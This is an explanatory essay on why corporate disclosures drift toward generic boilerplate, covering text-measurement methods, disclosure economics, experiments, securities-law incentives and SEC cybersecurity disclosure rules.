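# Why voluntary disclosure drifts toward boilerplate, and what keeps it informative

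## What counts as boilerplate and how it is measured

Corporate disclosure is the information a company publishes about its finances, operations and risks. Investors use it to price shares, regulators use it to supervise companies, and customers, employees and campaigners use it to judge how companies behave. The law requires some of this disclosure, and companies volunteer the rest. In both cases the company usually writes the text itself, and readers have long complained that much of it could have come from any company. They have said this about financial reports, statements on forced labour and climate, and most recently what developers of artificial intelligence (AI) publish about the safety of their systems.

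*The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) reprints two American filings from opposite ends of the range of specificity. In December 2007 Williams Controls, a maker of vehicle parts, told investors that the Volvo Group accounted for 17% of its net sales that year, Paccar for 14% and Freightliner for 13%. In March 2010 Tennant, which makes cleaning machines, warned that it bought some components from a single supplier and that a delay could harm its business, but it did not name the components or the supplier.

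Tennant's warning is close to boilerplate, which is text so generic that it could appear unchanged in another organisation's disclosure. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, similarly tells companies to avoid risk descriptions that would fit any firm. One of its reviewers objected to a passage on pension assets by Eagle Materials, a building-materials company, as "too broad and generic".

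### Four properties that go under one name

Critics often use "boilerplate" for several different faults. One is similarity between firms, the overlap between one company's text and its peers'. Another is stickiness, the repetition of an organisation's own text from one year to the next. A third is redundancy, which is repetition inside a single document. A fourth is low specificity, which means that a disclosure names few particular facts, such as amounts, dates, places, systems, people or thresholds.

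A disclosure can have one of these properties without the others. A company with one factory on a flood plain may print the same paragraph about it every year. That paragraph is sticky, but it is also specific and unlike anything a competitor would write. Another company may describe its risks vaguely, but in words that nobody else has used.

In *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) measured the properties separately in 75,991 annual reports that American companies filed on the SEC's form 10-K between 1996 and 2013. In the median report, 67% of the words were in sentences with phrases carried over from the company's previous report, 29% were in sentences with stock phrases common to many firms, and 6% were in sentences repeated verbatim elsewhere in the same report. The median report contained about 51 specific terms per 1,000 words. Stickiness,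 stock phrasing and redundancy all rose over the period while specificity fell, which may be why people readily treat them as one problem. But a remedy for one need not affect the others. For example, a rule against duplication would shorten a report without making the remaining sentences more specific.

### Why a common format is not boilerplate

A standardised format is a fixed set of questions or measures that makes answers comparable. For example, two companies may report their greenhouse gas emissions in tables with the same rows and units. One may report ten times the emissions of the other, and a reader can see this at once only because the rows match. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting standards, makes this point in its definition of comparability: "like things must look alike and different things must look different".

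The field's vocabulary obscures the difference between generic wording and a common format. The IFRS Foundation's *Disclosure of Accounting Policies* (2021) rates information about how a company applied accounting rules to its own circumstances as more useful than "standardised information". The term here refers to generic wording, not to common tables or questions. International standard setters want disclosures to be both comparable and specific. Gilbert + Tobin's *ISSB launches global sustainability and climate disclosure standards*, a law firm's summary of the international sustainability standard IFRS S1, lists comparability between companies among the aims, along with avoiding generic information and unnecessary duplication.

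### Three freedoms

A disclosure regime can let a company decide whether to publish, what to write, and whether anyone outside the company checks the result. People who call a regime voluntary do not always say which of these choices they mean.

A company can be required to publish a disclosure and still have discretion over its content. Since December 2005, the SEC has required American annual reports to include a risk-factor section, known as Item 1A. But the rule requires only a description in words of the most significant risks, and the company decides what that description contains. British law similarly requires large companies to publish a modern slavery statement but leaves them wide choice over what goes into it. Several regimes that people describe as voluntary work this way.

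Australia has an example of the opposite arrangement. The AASB, the country's accounting standards board, wrote its general sustainability standard for entities that disclose voluntarily. These entities can choose not to disclose, but if they follow the standard, they must cover what it specifies.

Assurance is a check of a disclosure by an outside party that reports its own conclusion. A company may commission it even if the disclosure is voluntary, and mandatory disclosures may lack it.

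Hope and colleagues report that between 2006 and 2011 the average risk-factor section (Item 1A) grew from 4,193 to 6,051 words, while names and figures fell from 5.57% to 5.22% of the text. Companies gave more specific facts in total, but the general prose grew faster. The SEC had made the section compulsory and was urging companies to be specific, but it had not prescribed which facts to give.

### How the measures work

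Researchers can't read tens of thousands of annual reports, so they use computers to count features of the text. They mostly use three measures, each of which captures a different property.

Shared phrases are the most direct test for boilerplate. Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2014), in *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting*, listed every run of four consecutive words in each sentence of each annual report. They marked a sentence as possible boilerplate if it contained a run found in 60% to 80% of reports from the same country. They excluded runs found in more than 80% because inspection showed that these were mostly ordinary grammar ("as a result of") or wording that regulation prescribes. A report's score is the percentage of its words in marked sentences. The reasoning comes from plagiarism detection, where identical phrases suggest copying because independent writers rarely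 use them, even when they discuss the same subject.

Cosine similarity compares whole documents. The researcher drops grammatical words such as "the" and "of", then represents each document as a list of word counts, which mathematicians treat as a vector. For documents A and B:

similarity = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

The numerator multiplies the two documents' counts for each word and adds up the products. Each term in the denominator is the square root of the sum of one document's squared counts, and dividing by these terms removes the direct effect of length. The score is 1 for two documents that use words in identical proportions and 0 for two that share no words. Lang and Stice-Lawrence compared each company with the 30 companies closest to it in size in the same industry and year, and took the median score.

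A third approach measures specificity. Hope and colleagues used a program that recognises names in text to count mentions of persons, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates. They divided the count by the number of words, again leaving out grammatical ones. As a check, they asked accounting students to rate 95 risk sections for specificity on a five-point scale. The ratings correlated with the computed scores at 0.51, which is respectable but leaves much of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

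Two invented sentences illustrate the arithmetic. The generic one is "The loss of a key supplier could adversely affect our business." The specific one is "Brennick, our supplier in Gdansk, provided 62% of our steel in 2023." The cosine score compares each with a competitor's sentence, "The loss of a major supplier could adversely affect our results." In this example, the phrase "could adversely affect our" appears in 70% of the country's reports.

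| Measure | Generic sentence | Specific sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words in marked sentences | 11 of 11 = 100% | 0 of 12 = 0% |
| Cosine similarity with the competitor's sentence | 4 ÷ (√6 × √6) = 0.67 | 1 ÷ (√7 × √6) = 0.15 |
| Names and figures as a share of words | 0 of 6 = 0 | 4 of 7 = 0.57 |

After removing grammatical words, the generic sentence has six words left and shares four of them with the competitor ("loss", "supplier", "adversely" and "affect"). The specific sentence has seven words left and shares only "supplier". Its four specific items are Brennick, Gdansk, 62% and 2023.

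Measuring stickiness also requires the previous year's report. Dyer and colleagues looked for runs of eight words repeated from the same company's previous filing. The generic sentence would contain several such runs if the company reprinted it. If the company reprinted the specific sentence with a new percentage and year, the longest repeated run would be six words, so the sentence would not count as sticky.

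The measures agree on single sentences but often disagree on long documents, where cosine similarity is the hardest to interpret. Before computing it, Lang and Stice-Lawrence deleted every word outside a business dictionary, partly to remove proper nouns. This also removes figures, so two emissions tables with identical row labels and entirely different numbers would score 1. High scores are therefore to be expected from both wholesale copying and a well-designed common format. In Lang and Stice-Lawrence's data, the phrase-based boilerplate score had a correlation of only 0.12 with similarity to non-American peers and −0.14 with similarity to American peers.

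### What happened when accounting rules changed

Lang and Stice-Lawrence applied these measures to 87,608 English-language annual reports from more than 15,000 companies in 42 countries outside the United States, covering 1998 to 2011. On average about 7% of a report's words sat in boilerplate sentences. (The 29% that Dyer and colleagues found in American filings is not on the same scale, since they compared each report with a different pool of documents.)

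The main test uses a change in 2005, when many countries made International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) compulsory for listed companies, a decision largely outside any one company's control. The test compares the change in reports from companies that had to switch with the change over the same years in reports from companies that did not, a design known as difference-in-differences.

Boilerplate fell by 0.58 percentage points relative to the comparison group, or roughly a twelfth of its average level, while the text outside boilerplate sentences grew by about 22%. Similarity to non-American peers rose by 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.047 when adopters were compared only with other adopters. Reports therefore became more alike and less formulaic at the same time, which shows that similarity and boilerplate are different things. The subjects that expanded included financial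 instruments, executive pay and employee share options, on which IFRS requires specific facts. The new standards left companies less freedom over content, which is the most likely reason the results differ from the American experience with Item 1A.

The evidence on outside checking is weaker. Companies that used one of the five largest audit firms had slightly less boilerplate, by 0.09 points. The difference disappeared when each company was compared only with itself over time, but few companies changed auditor, so this test had little power to detect an effect.

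Analyst coverage also varied with the text of companies' reports. Among companies that had to adopt IFRS, the typical one gained about 1.2 analysts relative to the comparison group. The gain was about two where length and comparability had improved most, and close to zero where boilerplate and hard-to-read prose had increased most. Lang and Stice-Lawrence are reluctant to call this cause and effect, which is reasonable because a company that takes trouble over its report may attract analysts for other reasons.

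### How investors and analysts responded to specific risk disclosures

Hope and colleagues studied 14,865 annual filings from 2006 to 2011. If the risk section contains news, share prices should move when it appears, so they measured the size of the abnormal price movement over the three days around each filing. They ignored its direction because a specific disclosure may reassure or alarm investors.

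A one-standard-deviation increase in specificity was associated with an extra movement of 0.08 percentage points, compared with an average of 4%. Abnormal trading volume was about 2% higher, though this result was less statistically significant. These effects are small, about what one might expect from one section of a long document that investors receive after the company has announced its earnings.

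Companies' 2006 specificity scores were unrelated to price movements around their filings from 2001 to 2004, before the section was compulsory. This counts against the explanation that companies that write specifically have some other fixed trait that moves prices. The price and volume effects appeared only among companies with no research and development spending, which probably have fewer secrets to protect from rivals. The effects came mostly from figures, especially sums of money and dates, and the effect of names alone was not statistically significant.

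Hope and colleagues tested the effect on analysts using forecasts from Morgan Stanley, which since 2007 has required its equity analysts to publish an optimistic, a pessimistic and a central forecast of a share's price a year ahead. An analyst who understands a company's risks should give a wider range when the central forecast is more likely to miss badly. The researchers collected 627 cases by hand, 260 from the fifth of companies with the most specific risk disclosures and 367 from the fifth with the least specific. In the least specific group, the width of the range had no reliable relationship with the eventual miss. In the most specific group, a range 10 percentage points wider went with a miss about 1.6 points larger. This result is more interesting than the price movements because it concerns whether readers understood the risk, not just whether they reacted, though it comes from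 only one bank's analysts.

### What a text score leaves out

None of these measures can show whether a statement is true. If Brennick had supplied 26% of the steel, the sentence claiming 62% would still score 0.57. Hope and colleagues explicitly assume that companies can give or withhold specific facts but cannot publish false ones. That assumption may be tolerable for filings under securities law, where shareholders can sue, but it is much less safe for a document that no regulator reads. A false figure of 62% is easier to expose than a false claim about "a key supplier", but only if someone checks it against the invoices.

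A program that counts the names in a document also cannot detect which names are missing. In September 2015, shareholders sued the furniture retailer Wayfair, alleging that its risk section had discussed competition without naming a particular competitor, Overstock. The program doesn't weigh importance either, so a company could raise its score by repeatedly mentioning the date and town of its founding.

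Strong reactions from readers also do not prove that a disclosure is informative. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* reports controlled experiments in which greater specificity about the causes of a risk made participants more willing to invest, because the uncertainty felt more knowable. A company might therefore benefit from precise wording whether or not it had the risk under control.

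Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not capture usefulness directly, and Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, advises against drawing strong conclusions from any single finding in their study. Some newer research uses language models to rate the substance of a passage instead of counting its features, which handles irrelevant detail better than counting names does. These ratings do not detect false statements, because they are based on the same text. To detect those, someone has to compare the disclosure with evidence the company did not write, such as an inspection, an audit or the record of an incident.

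## Why companies converge on generic wording

Economic theory once predicted that boilerplate would hardly exist. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will do so, even if the quality is mediocre and no law requires it. Every seller discloses because buyers assume the worst about any seller who stays silent. Economists call this unravelling.

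Suppose each company has a score for how well it controls some risk, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and investors value each company at its expected score. If every company stayed silent, investors would value each at 0.5, the average. Companies above 0.5 would then gain by publishing their scores. Investors would infer that the silent companies were below 0.5 and value them at only 0.25. Companies between 0.25 and 0.5 would then gain by publishing too, and investors would halve their valuation of the remaining silent companies again. This would continue until only a company with a score of 0 had no reason to publish.

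The argument depends on some strong conditions. Publishing must be free, and readers must be able to verify what they read, or a bad company could claim a good score. Readers must also know that the company has the information, be sceptical enough to treat silence as bad news, and agree on what counts as better. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when products have several attributes and customers want different things, even a high-quality firm may keep quiet when disclosure is free.

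Real markets often fail to unravel, so some sellers keep unfavorable information to themselves. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) lists several examples from earlier research: makers of high-fat salad dressings did not volunteer the fat content, weak American health plans did not seek independent accreditation, and film studios did not screen poor films for critics in advance. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the explanations, which include the cost of disclosure, what buyers already know and sellers' strategic motives.

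### When silence pays

Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 worked out what happens when a company must pay for a test or an audit to disclose information, or when disclosure harms it by informing the wrong people. For example, a company that names its best supplier informs its rivals, and one that describes its cyber defences informs attackers.

Call the cost c, and suppose that companies below some threshold t stay silent. Investors then pay t ÷ 2 for a silent company, the average of that group. A company exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between publishing and silence:

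t − c = t ÷ 2, so t = 2c

If publishing costs 0.1, the lowest-scoring fifth of companies stay silent. A company with a score of 0.15 would keep only 0.05 after paying to publish, but investors would value it at 0.1 if it stayed silent. At a cost of 0.5, no company gains by publishing.

Ronald Dye in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon in 1988, kept disclosure free but dropped the condition that readers know the company is informed. Suppose that a company knows its own score only with probability q. Some silent companies have nothing to report, and companies with bad scores can hide among them. The threshold is the score that equals the average of the whole silent group:

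t = [(1 − q) × ½ + q × t × t/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + q × t]

The first term in the numerator represents the uninformed companies, whose average is ½, and the second represents the informed companies that withhold what they know. Solving for t gives t = √(1 − q) ÷ (1 + √(1 − q)).

| Probability that a company knows its score | Informed companies stay silent below | Share of all companies that are silent |
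|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% |

In the model, even a small chance that a company is uninformed lets many informed companies stay silent. If one company in a hundred is uninformed, one in ten stays silent. The model fits new risks best, because readers can't easily tell a company that never measured its exposure from one that did and disliked the result. Companies also sometimes choose not to find out. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that a duty to publish test results can discourage a seller from testing.

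Weak companies can also stay silent when some investors are not sceptical. Suppose a quarter of investors assume a silent company is average, and the price reflects the mean of all investors' estimates. The lowest fifth of companies then stay silent, the same share as with a disclosure cost of 0.1.

### From silence to generic text

All these models let a company say nothing, but a company that must file a risk section cannot. It can still write a sentence that is true of every company, such as "we face intense competition". A company with any score between 0 and 1 could write that, so readers learn nothing about the company's score from it, which makes it equivalent to silence in the models.

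The same thresholds therefore apply when companies must publish a document but can choose what it says. If giving specific facts costs a company 0.1, and generic text is free and satisfies the rule, the top four-fifths of companies will be specific and the lowest fifth, which would have stayed silent without the rule, will write boilerplate. The rule may even help those companies, since readers are less likely to notice an empty paragraph in a 6,000-word risk section than a blank page.

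Companies may write boilerplate because they are hiding bad news, because they never measured the risk, or because they are protecting a real secret. A reader can't tell which from the text alone, so boilerplate is not proof of bad news.

### What people do in the laboratory

Companies rarely reveal why they chose a vague sentence, so economists have studied the choice in games played for money. In the basic version, a sender sees a secret number and decides whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess, while the sender earns more for a high one.

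In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin found that senders in their experiment revealed good numbers and withheld bad ones. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would react to silence, and many receivers were not sceptical enough of it. Play moved towards full disclosure, known as unravelling, only when players learned the true number after every round. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann report that unravelling is incomplete in most experiments of this kind, and that players with the worst information are not the only ones who conceal it.

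In the experiment closest to boilerplate, Deversi and colleagues had 158 people in Munich play 15 rounds of a game with numbers from 0 to 5. Under a precise rule, senders could give the exact number or stay silent. Under a flexible rule, they could also give any range that contained the number. A sender with a 2 could say "between 2 and 5", much as a college ranked tenth calls itself a top-ten college.

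Under the precise rule, senders disclosed 51.5% of the time. Those with a 0 or a 1 almost never did, while more than 80% of those with a 3, 4 or 5 did. The silent senders' numbers averaged about 1.25, but receivers guessed about 1.7. Under the flexible rule, disclosure rose to 75%. Senders with a 2 or more usually gave a range from their true number up to 5, the most flattering true range. Receivers tended to guess either the bottom of the range, which was usually right, or the middle, which was too high.

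Many people who won't publish a precise bad number will therefore publish a vague one. But senders could stay silent under both rules, so the experiment did not test a law that requires a statement without specifying the wording.

The evidence that precision helps readers is mixed. Naive receivers made significantly smaller errors under the precise rule, but the improvement across all receivers was not statistically significant. It became significant at the 10% level after the researchers removed 12 cases in which a sender with a 5 stayed silent, 11 of them under the precise rule. A finding that depends on excluding cases after seeing the results is a weak basis for policy, although the direction of the effect matches the model's prediction.

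Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, removed the option of silence. Their 294 participants played 30 rounds at a Harvard laboratory, switching randomly between sender and receiver. The sender had to report a number from 1 to 10 truthfully but could present it as a sum of up to 20 positive and negative numbers. A 3 might appear as 8, −6, 9 and −8. The receiver had 60 seconds to work out the total. If receivers treated long sums as a sign of a low number, every sender with a number above 1 would keep the report simple, by the same logic as before.

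Senders used five numbers or fewer in less than half of their reports. When the secret number was 1 or 2, more than 72% of them used at least 15. These long reports helped the senders, because receivers guessed 4.2 on average when the secret number averaged 3.7. Receivers still guessed too high in the second half of the game, even though they learned the true number after each round. Players had learned from feedback to distrust silence, but they did not learn to distrust complexity to the same degree.

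The reason is less certain. In an October 2018 draft, Jin and colleagues concluded that receivers understood the senders' strategy but overestimated their own arithmetic ability. After the game, participants estimated that the longest reports had concealed an average of 2.5, which was below the true average. In a separate arithmetic test, 34% got all four sums right, but 42% believed they had. In a February 2021 revision, Jin and colleagues attributed the errors to both naivety and overconfidence. They classed 12.6% of participants as naive about complexity and 33.8% as overconfident, and a model with both biases fit the guesses best.

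This experiment is more relevant to the length of corporate documents than to generic wording. A patient receiver could always work out the truth by adding up the numbers, but a reader can't recover a supplier's name from a sentence that omits it. Length is also an ambiguous sign outside the laboratory. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* cites some research in which managers added complexity to convey detail and other research in which they added it to obscure.

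### Legal shelter

American law gives companies another reason to be vague. Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act in 1995, partly because it worried that lawsuits discouraged managers from making forecasts. The act created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as sales projections. If a company accompanies a forecast with "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong, a court can dismiss a claim that the forecast misled shareholders, whatever the managers knew. Without adequate warnings, the company has weaker protection and may face costly discovery, in which the other side can demand its documents.

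The congressional report on the act said that boilerplate warnings would not be enough. But a specific warning covers fewer outcomes than a general one. If Williams Controls had warned only about losing Volvo's orders and then lost Paccar's, shareholders could have argued that it had not mentioned that risk. A warning about "the loss of a major customer" would have covered both.

*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) tests whether courts and the SEC in practice reward the vagueness they warn against. The researchers read more than 500 judicial opinions from 1996 to 2015. When judges found a company's warnings inadequate, the most common reason was that it had left out an important risk. Some judges treated length as a sign of substance. One noted in Motorola's favour that its risk factors extended "beyond eight pages". In another case, the court approved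 a company's warnings because they were "virtually identical" to language an appeals court had already accepted.

The statistical test covers 144 lawsuits in which a judge ruled explicitly on the warnings. A company at the 75th percentile for lack of specificity was 13.7% less likely to receive an adverse ruling than one at the 25th. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile for length was associated with a 7.6% lower probability of an adverse ruling, though this result was less robust. The effect of low specificity came mainly from omitting names rather than figures. Sharing phrases with other companies in the industry made no reliable difference.

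The pattern was nearly the reverse for the SEC. The researchers compared 1,607 cases in which the SEC sent a comment letter about a company's risk factors with about 32,000 in which it did not. Companies that shared more phrases with their industry were less likely to receive a letter, but moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of shared phrasing lowered the probability by only about 0.5%. Phrases common to companies in every industry had no such effect. SEC staff specialise by industry, so text that looks normal for the industry may attract less attention.

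In a random sample of 200 SEC letters, the most frequent complaint was lack of specificity. But the SEC asked companies to add a risk factor in 57 of the letters and to remove one in only seven. A company that reads its competitors' letters could reasonably conclude that omitting a risk is more dangerous than padding the disclosure.

The researchers caution that these relationships may not be causal, because the vaguer warnings may have been better in ways that a program does not measure. The sample is also small and includes only companies that shareholders had sued. Still, the judges' stated reasons fit the statistical result, so legal protection is a credible explanation for vague wording in American filings. It is a much weaker explanation for documents that carry little risk of a lawsuit.

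### Imitation and shared templates

Even companies that face no lawsuit have to decide what makes a disclosure acceptable, and the easiest guide is what others have published. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that three pressures make organisations in the same field more alike. Coercive pressure comes from laws and powerful partners. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy each other when they are unsure what to do. Normative pressure comes largely from the professions, whose members share training and carry the same ideas from one employer to the next.

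In 1977, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt the policies and structures outsiders expect, because this earns legitimacy, and then keep them separate from their daily work. Sociologists call this decoupling. For example, a retailer may publish a policy on forced labour that its buyers never consult, or an AI developer may revise its safety framework without changing how it releases models. If a company only needs to show that it has a policy, it can copy a competitor's wording.

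Copying also leaves companies with text that contains fewer facts, even when they copy in good faith. A company can reuse a competitor's sentence only if the sentence is true of both companies, so only the general sentences spread.

Professional advisers make copying easier. Large audit firms offer disclosure services that include templates based on similar companies' filings. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* reports that a director at one of the four largest firms said his firm keeps a database of risk factors for clients to consult. He said it also catalogues the SEC's comment letters, which lets it estimate how likely a client's draft is to attract one. Outside the United States, however, Lang and Stice-Lawrence found slightly less boilerplate among clients of the largest audit firms.

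A 2026 study, *Institutional pressures and ESG disclosure similarity*, uses letters to shareholders to test the three pressures, because company leaders can write almost whatever they want in them. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance.) The researchers coded 156 letters from large European companies for the 2022 financial year against a list of 18 topics and measured how many topics each pair of companies shared. They then tested whether companies were more alike if they were both inside or both outside the EU (coercive pressure), in the same cultural region (normative) or in the same industry (mimetic).

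Only cultural region had a statistically significant effect, and it was small. Companies in the same industry were not reliably more alike, but this seems to be weak evidence against imitation because the study measured shared topics rather than shared wording. Two letters on renewable energy would match even if one gave figures and the other gave slogans. The researchers also excluded generic statements about "sustainability", which removed much of what a reader would call boilerplate. Cultural region is also a poor proxy for the influence of professional advisers. The results suggest that companies in the same industry do not automatically cover the same subjects when they are free to choose, but they do not show whether companies copy each other's sentences.

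### The case for copied text

Lawyers have a reasonable defence of boilerplate, though it applies less well to disclosure than to contracts. Drafting from scratch is expensive, and new wording may contain new mistakes. Familiar wording can also acquire a settled meaning, because courts have interpreted it and experienced readers recognise it. This argument comes mostly from research on contracts and bonds, where the text defines the parties' rights and it clearly helps if everyone understands a clause the same way. Disclosure is supposed to describe how one company differs from another.

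McClane (2019) tested the defence in *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking*, using 2,751 American companies that first sold shares to the public between 1996 and 2015. These initial public offerings suit the test because investors usually know little about the company beyond its prospectus. McClane measured how much of each prospectus repeated text from other companies' offerings.

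Each additional 10% of boilerplate was associated with a modest saving of about $65,000 in legal fees. Boilerplate had no reliable relationship with auditors' or underwriters' fees, the speed of the deal, the amount of later amendment, or SEC scrutiny.

The losses were far larger. Companies usually sell their first shares for less than the market will pay, partly because investors want a discount for what they don't know. In some important sections of the prospectus, an additional 10% of boilerplate was associated with a 5.1% to 6.2% increase in this underpricing, which cost the company as much as $6 million on average. Analysts also disagreed more about companies with more boilerplate, whereas one would expect less disagreement if familiar wording efficiently conveyed a settled meaning.

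These are associations too. A young company with an unproven business may have little specific to say and may also be hard to value, in which case better drafting would not recover the $6 million. But the loss is so much larger than the saving that the defence would be weak even if most of the loss had other causes.

McClane also found that an additional 10% of boilerplate in some sections was associated with a 1.5% to 4% higher probability of a securities fraud suit over the offering. Vague text may make a suit more likely and still help the company once shareholders have sued, so this result can be consistent with the finding that vague warnings do better in court. The two findings also concern documents with different legal protection. The 1995 safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings, although an older doctrine developed by the courts gives some protection to forecasts with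 adequate warnings.

Wayfair, the furniture retailer that did not name Overstock as a competitor, illustrates both stages. By McClane's measure, half of the risk factors in its prospectus included language copied from other recent offerings, compared with an average of 32%. Its shares fell by more than 11% on the day analysts pointed out the omission, and shareholders sued. A judge dismissed the case in May 2016.

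McClane favors the explanation that companies accept these costs because boilerplate takes the place of investigation. A company can use it to obscure something sensitive or to cut short the investigation that should precede an offering. The lawyers who draft the disclosure may also weigh the costs differently from the owners, because copying a paragraph saves the lawyers time and they don't lose money from the underpricing.

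## Cybersecurity disclosure in US company filings

US rules on cybersecurity disclosure have tightened in steps since 2011. Each step removed some, but not all, of companies' discretion, so their filings show fairly well which requirements change what companies write and which mainly add length.

### Guidance in 2011 and 2018

In 2011, SEC staff noted that no disclosure requirement mentioned cybersecurity, but that several general ones, including the one covering risk factors, might still oblige companies to describe cyber risks and incidents. The Commission itself repeated and extended this advice in 2018, stressing the importance of cybersecurity policies and suggesting that companies consider restricting insiders' share trading after an incident.

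Neither document created a section for companies to fill in. Each company still decided whether its cyber risk was worth mentioning, where and in how much detail. In its later rule, the SEC (2023) reported that companies varied in how specifically they described the cause, scope and impact of incidents, and that some placed cyber risks among unrelated disclosures.

Haapamäki and Sihvonen (2026), in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, summarise research by Li, No and Wang on the years before and after the 2011 guidance. Before the guidance, few companies mentioned cyber risk, and a mention helped predict a later incident. Afterwards, companies of all kinds added a cyber risk factor, and the link with later breaches weakened. A company with little exposure had no reason to leave the risk out, since omitting a risk is legally more dangerous than listing an unnecessary one.

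Annual reports as a whole were also growing. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence traced most of the growth between 1996 and 2013 to risk factors, internal controls and fair-value accounting. Companies were therefore adding cyber warnings to a risk-factor section that was already getting longer.

### What companies warned about before an attack

Adams and Moore (2025), in *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?*, compared companies' warnings with what later happened to the companies. They identified 61 listed American companies among the victims in a public dataset of 946 ransomware incidents between 2018 and 2021, and collected 314 of those companies' annual reports. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) They used a program to extract paragraphs containing words such as "breach" and "phishing", then sorted the resulting 7,681 statements by hand into future risks,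 preventive measures, responses to incidents and damage suffered.

| Subject | Warned of it before the attack | Warned of it after the attack | Reported it as damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 18% | 59% | 61% |
| Business disruption | 94% | 100% | 78% |
| Loss of information | 92% | 98% | 49% |
| Harm to reputation | 90% | 97% | 27% |
| Legal costs | 78% | 90% | 44% |

Companies warned of almost every possible consequence of a breach but rarely of the kind of attack that hit them. Companies that warned of a particular consequence were also not statistically more or less likely to report it later. Companies often warned that a breach "could result in a materially adverse effect on our operations", which is true of any company that uses computers.

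In the companies' defence, ransomware spread quickly in 2020 and 2021, so a company writing in 2018 had less reason to single it out. The sample also contains only victims, so it can't show whether companies that escaped attack had written different warnings.

Even after an attack, only 14 of the 61 companies gave a figure for the damage. Insurance seems to have made them more likely to give one. Nine of the 16 companies that mentioned insurance when describing their losses gave a figure, compared with five of the other 45. Adams and Moore suggest that a company that files a claim is more likely to know what the incident cost. If so, some companies were vague because they had never measured their losses, as in the models where uninformed companies stay silent.

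Adams and Moore single out the insurer CNA's disclosure as one of the most informative. CNA reported that ransomware had disrupted its network in March 2021, that an intruder had copied personal information about staff and some policyholders, and that it did not expect its insurance to cover all the losses. But it did not give the cost or the number of people affected.

### The 2020 reform of risk factors

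In 2020 the SEC tried to reduce generic text throughout the risk-factor section. It told companies to discuss "material" risks rather than the "most significant" ones and to group them under headings. It discouraged companies from listing risks that could apply to any company, and any they did list had to go at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors". Companies whose section exceeded 15 pages also had to add a summary of up to two pages.

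Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi, in *SEC Risk Factors Disclosure Analysis*, followed 440 S&P 500 companies through their first three annual reports under the new rule. The average risk factor section grew from about 12 pages to 13.5, and the average number of risks rose slightly, from just over 31 to just over 31.5. New risk factors on COVID-19 and climate explain some of the growth, but the reform did not shorten the section.

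Nearly a third of the companies used the "General Risk Factors" heading each year, with an average of just under five risks listed there. Cybersecurity was among the most common. Kingsley and colleagues count using the heading as a failure to follow the SEC's advice. That seems a little harsh, because the rule provides the heading for generic risks, and readers can at least skip text that carries the label. Companies without the heading may have removed their generic risks or left them among the others.

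The SEC had discouraged generic text without asking for particular facts instead. Its next rule, which covered only cybersecurity, was more specific about what companies had to disclose.

### The 2023 rule and the yearly description

In July 2023 the SEC adopted a binding rule requiring both annual and event-driven disclosures. For financial years ending on or after 15 December 2023, annual reports must include a section, Item 1C, that describes the company's processes, if any, for managing material cyber risks, the board's oversight of those risks, and the role and expertise of the managers responsible. The company must also say whether cyber risks have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to.

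A company must report a cyber incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for important news between regular filings, within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. An incident is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important.

Companies therefore must address these subjects, but they still choose the wording. They also decide whether an incident is material, and the four-day deadline starts only once they decide that it is.

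Item 1C added new content to company filings but did not replace the generic cyber warnings already there. Haapamäki and Sihvonen trained a program to sort sentences by topic and applied it to 3,440 companies' filings. In the ordinary risk factors, about 76% of cyber sentences were about possible harm, and this share barely changed between 2022 and 2024. In Item 1C, 43% were about processes for managing risk and 20% were about the board. The median company added 29 sentences in Item 1C while its older warnings went from 25 sentences to 26, so the total more than doubled.

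The rule worked best where it required companies to state a plain fact. Just before the rule, only three of the 440 companies whose filings Kingsley and colleagues read gave the titles of the executives in charge of cybersecurity in their risk factors. *Cybersecurity Disclosure Overview*, by Handler, Lapitskaya and colleagues, covers the first Item 1C sections of 97 companies in the S&P 100, and 99% of those companies listed at least one position responsible for cybersecurity. The samples differ, and some companies may have named these officers elsewhere before the rule, but the gap is too large for these factors to explain much of it.

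Companies were more evasive when the rule asked for a judgement. Handler and colleagues, who wrote the survey for the law firm Gibson Dunn, sorted the answers to the question about material effects:

- 40% said no for both the past and the future, largely in the rule's own words. More than half of these companies qualified the answer with a phrase such as "not aware", and 44% added that they could give no assurance about the future.
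- 38% followed the rule's wording for the past but changed or avoided the question about the future. Some said that cyber risks, "if realized", were reasonably likely to have a material effect, which any company could say.
- 22% gave no direct answer in Item 1C, and most of them referred readers to the risk factors.

A plain "no" in the rule's own words is easy to compare with another company's "yes", but qualifications and cross-references make the answers hard to use. From 2025, companies also had to add machine-readable tags to Item 1C, including a true-or-false flag for material effects. Handler and colleagues expected this flag to force a choice on companies that had avoided a clear answer in their prose.

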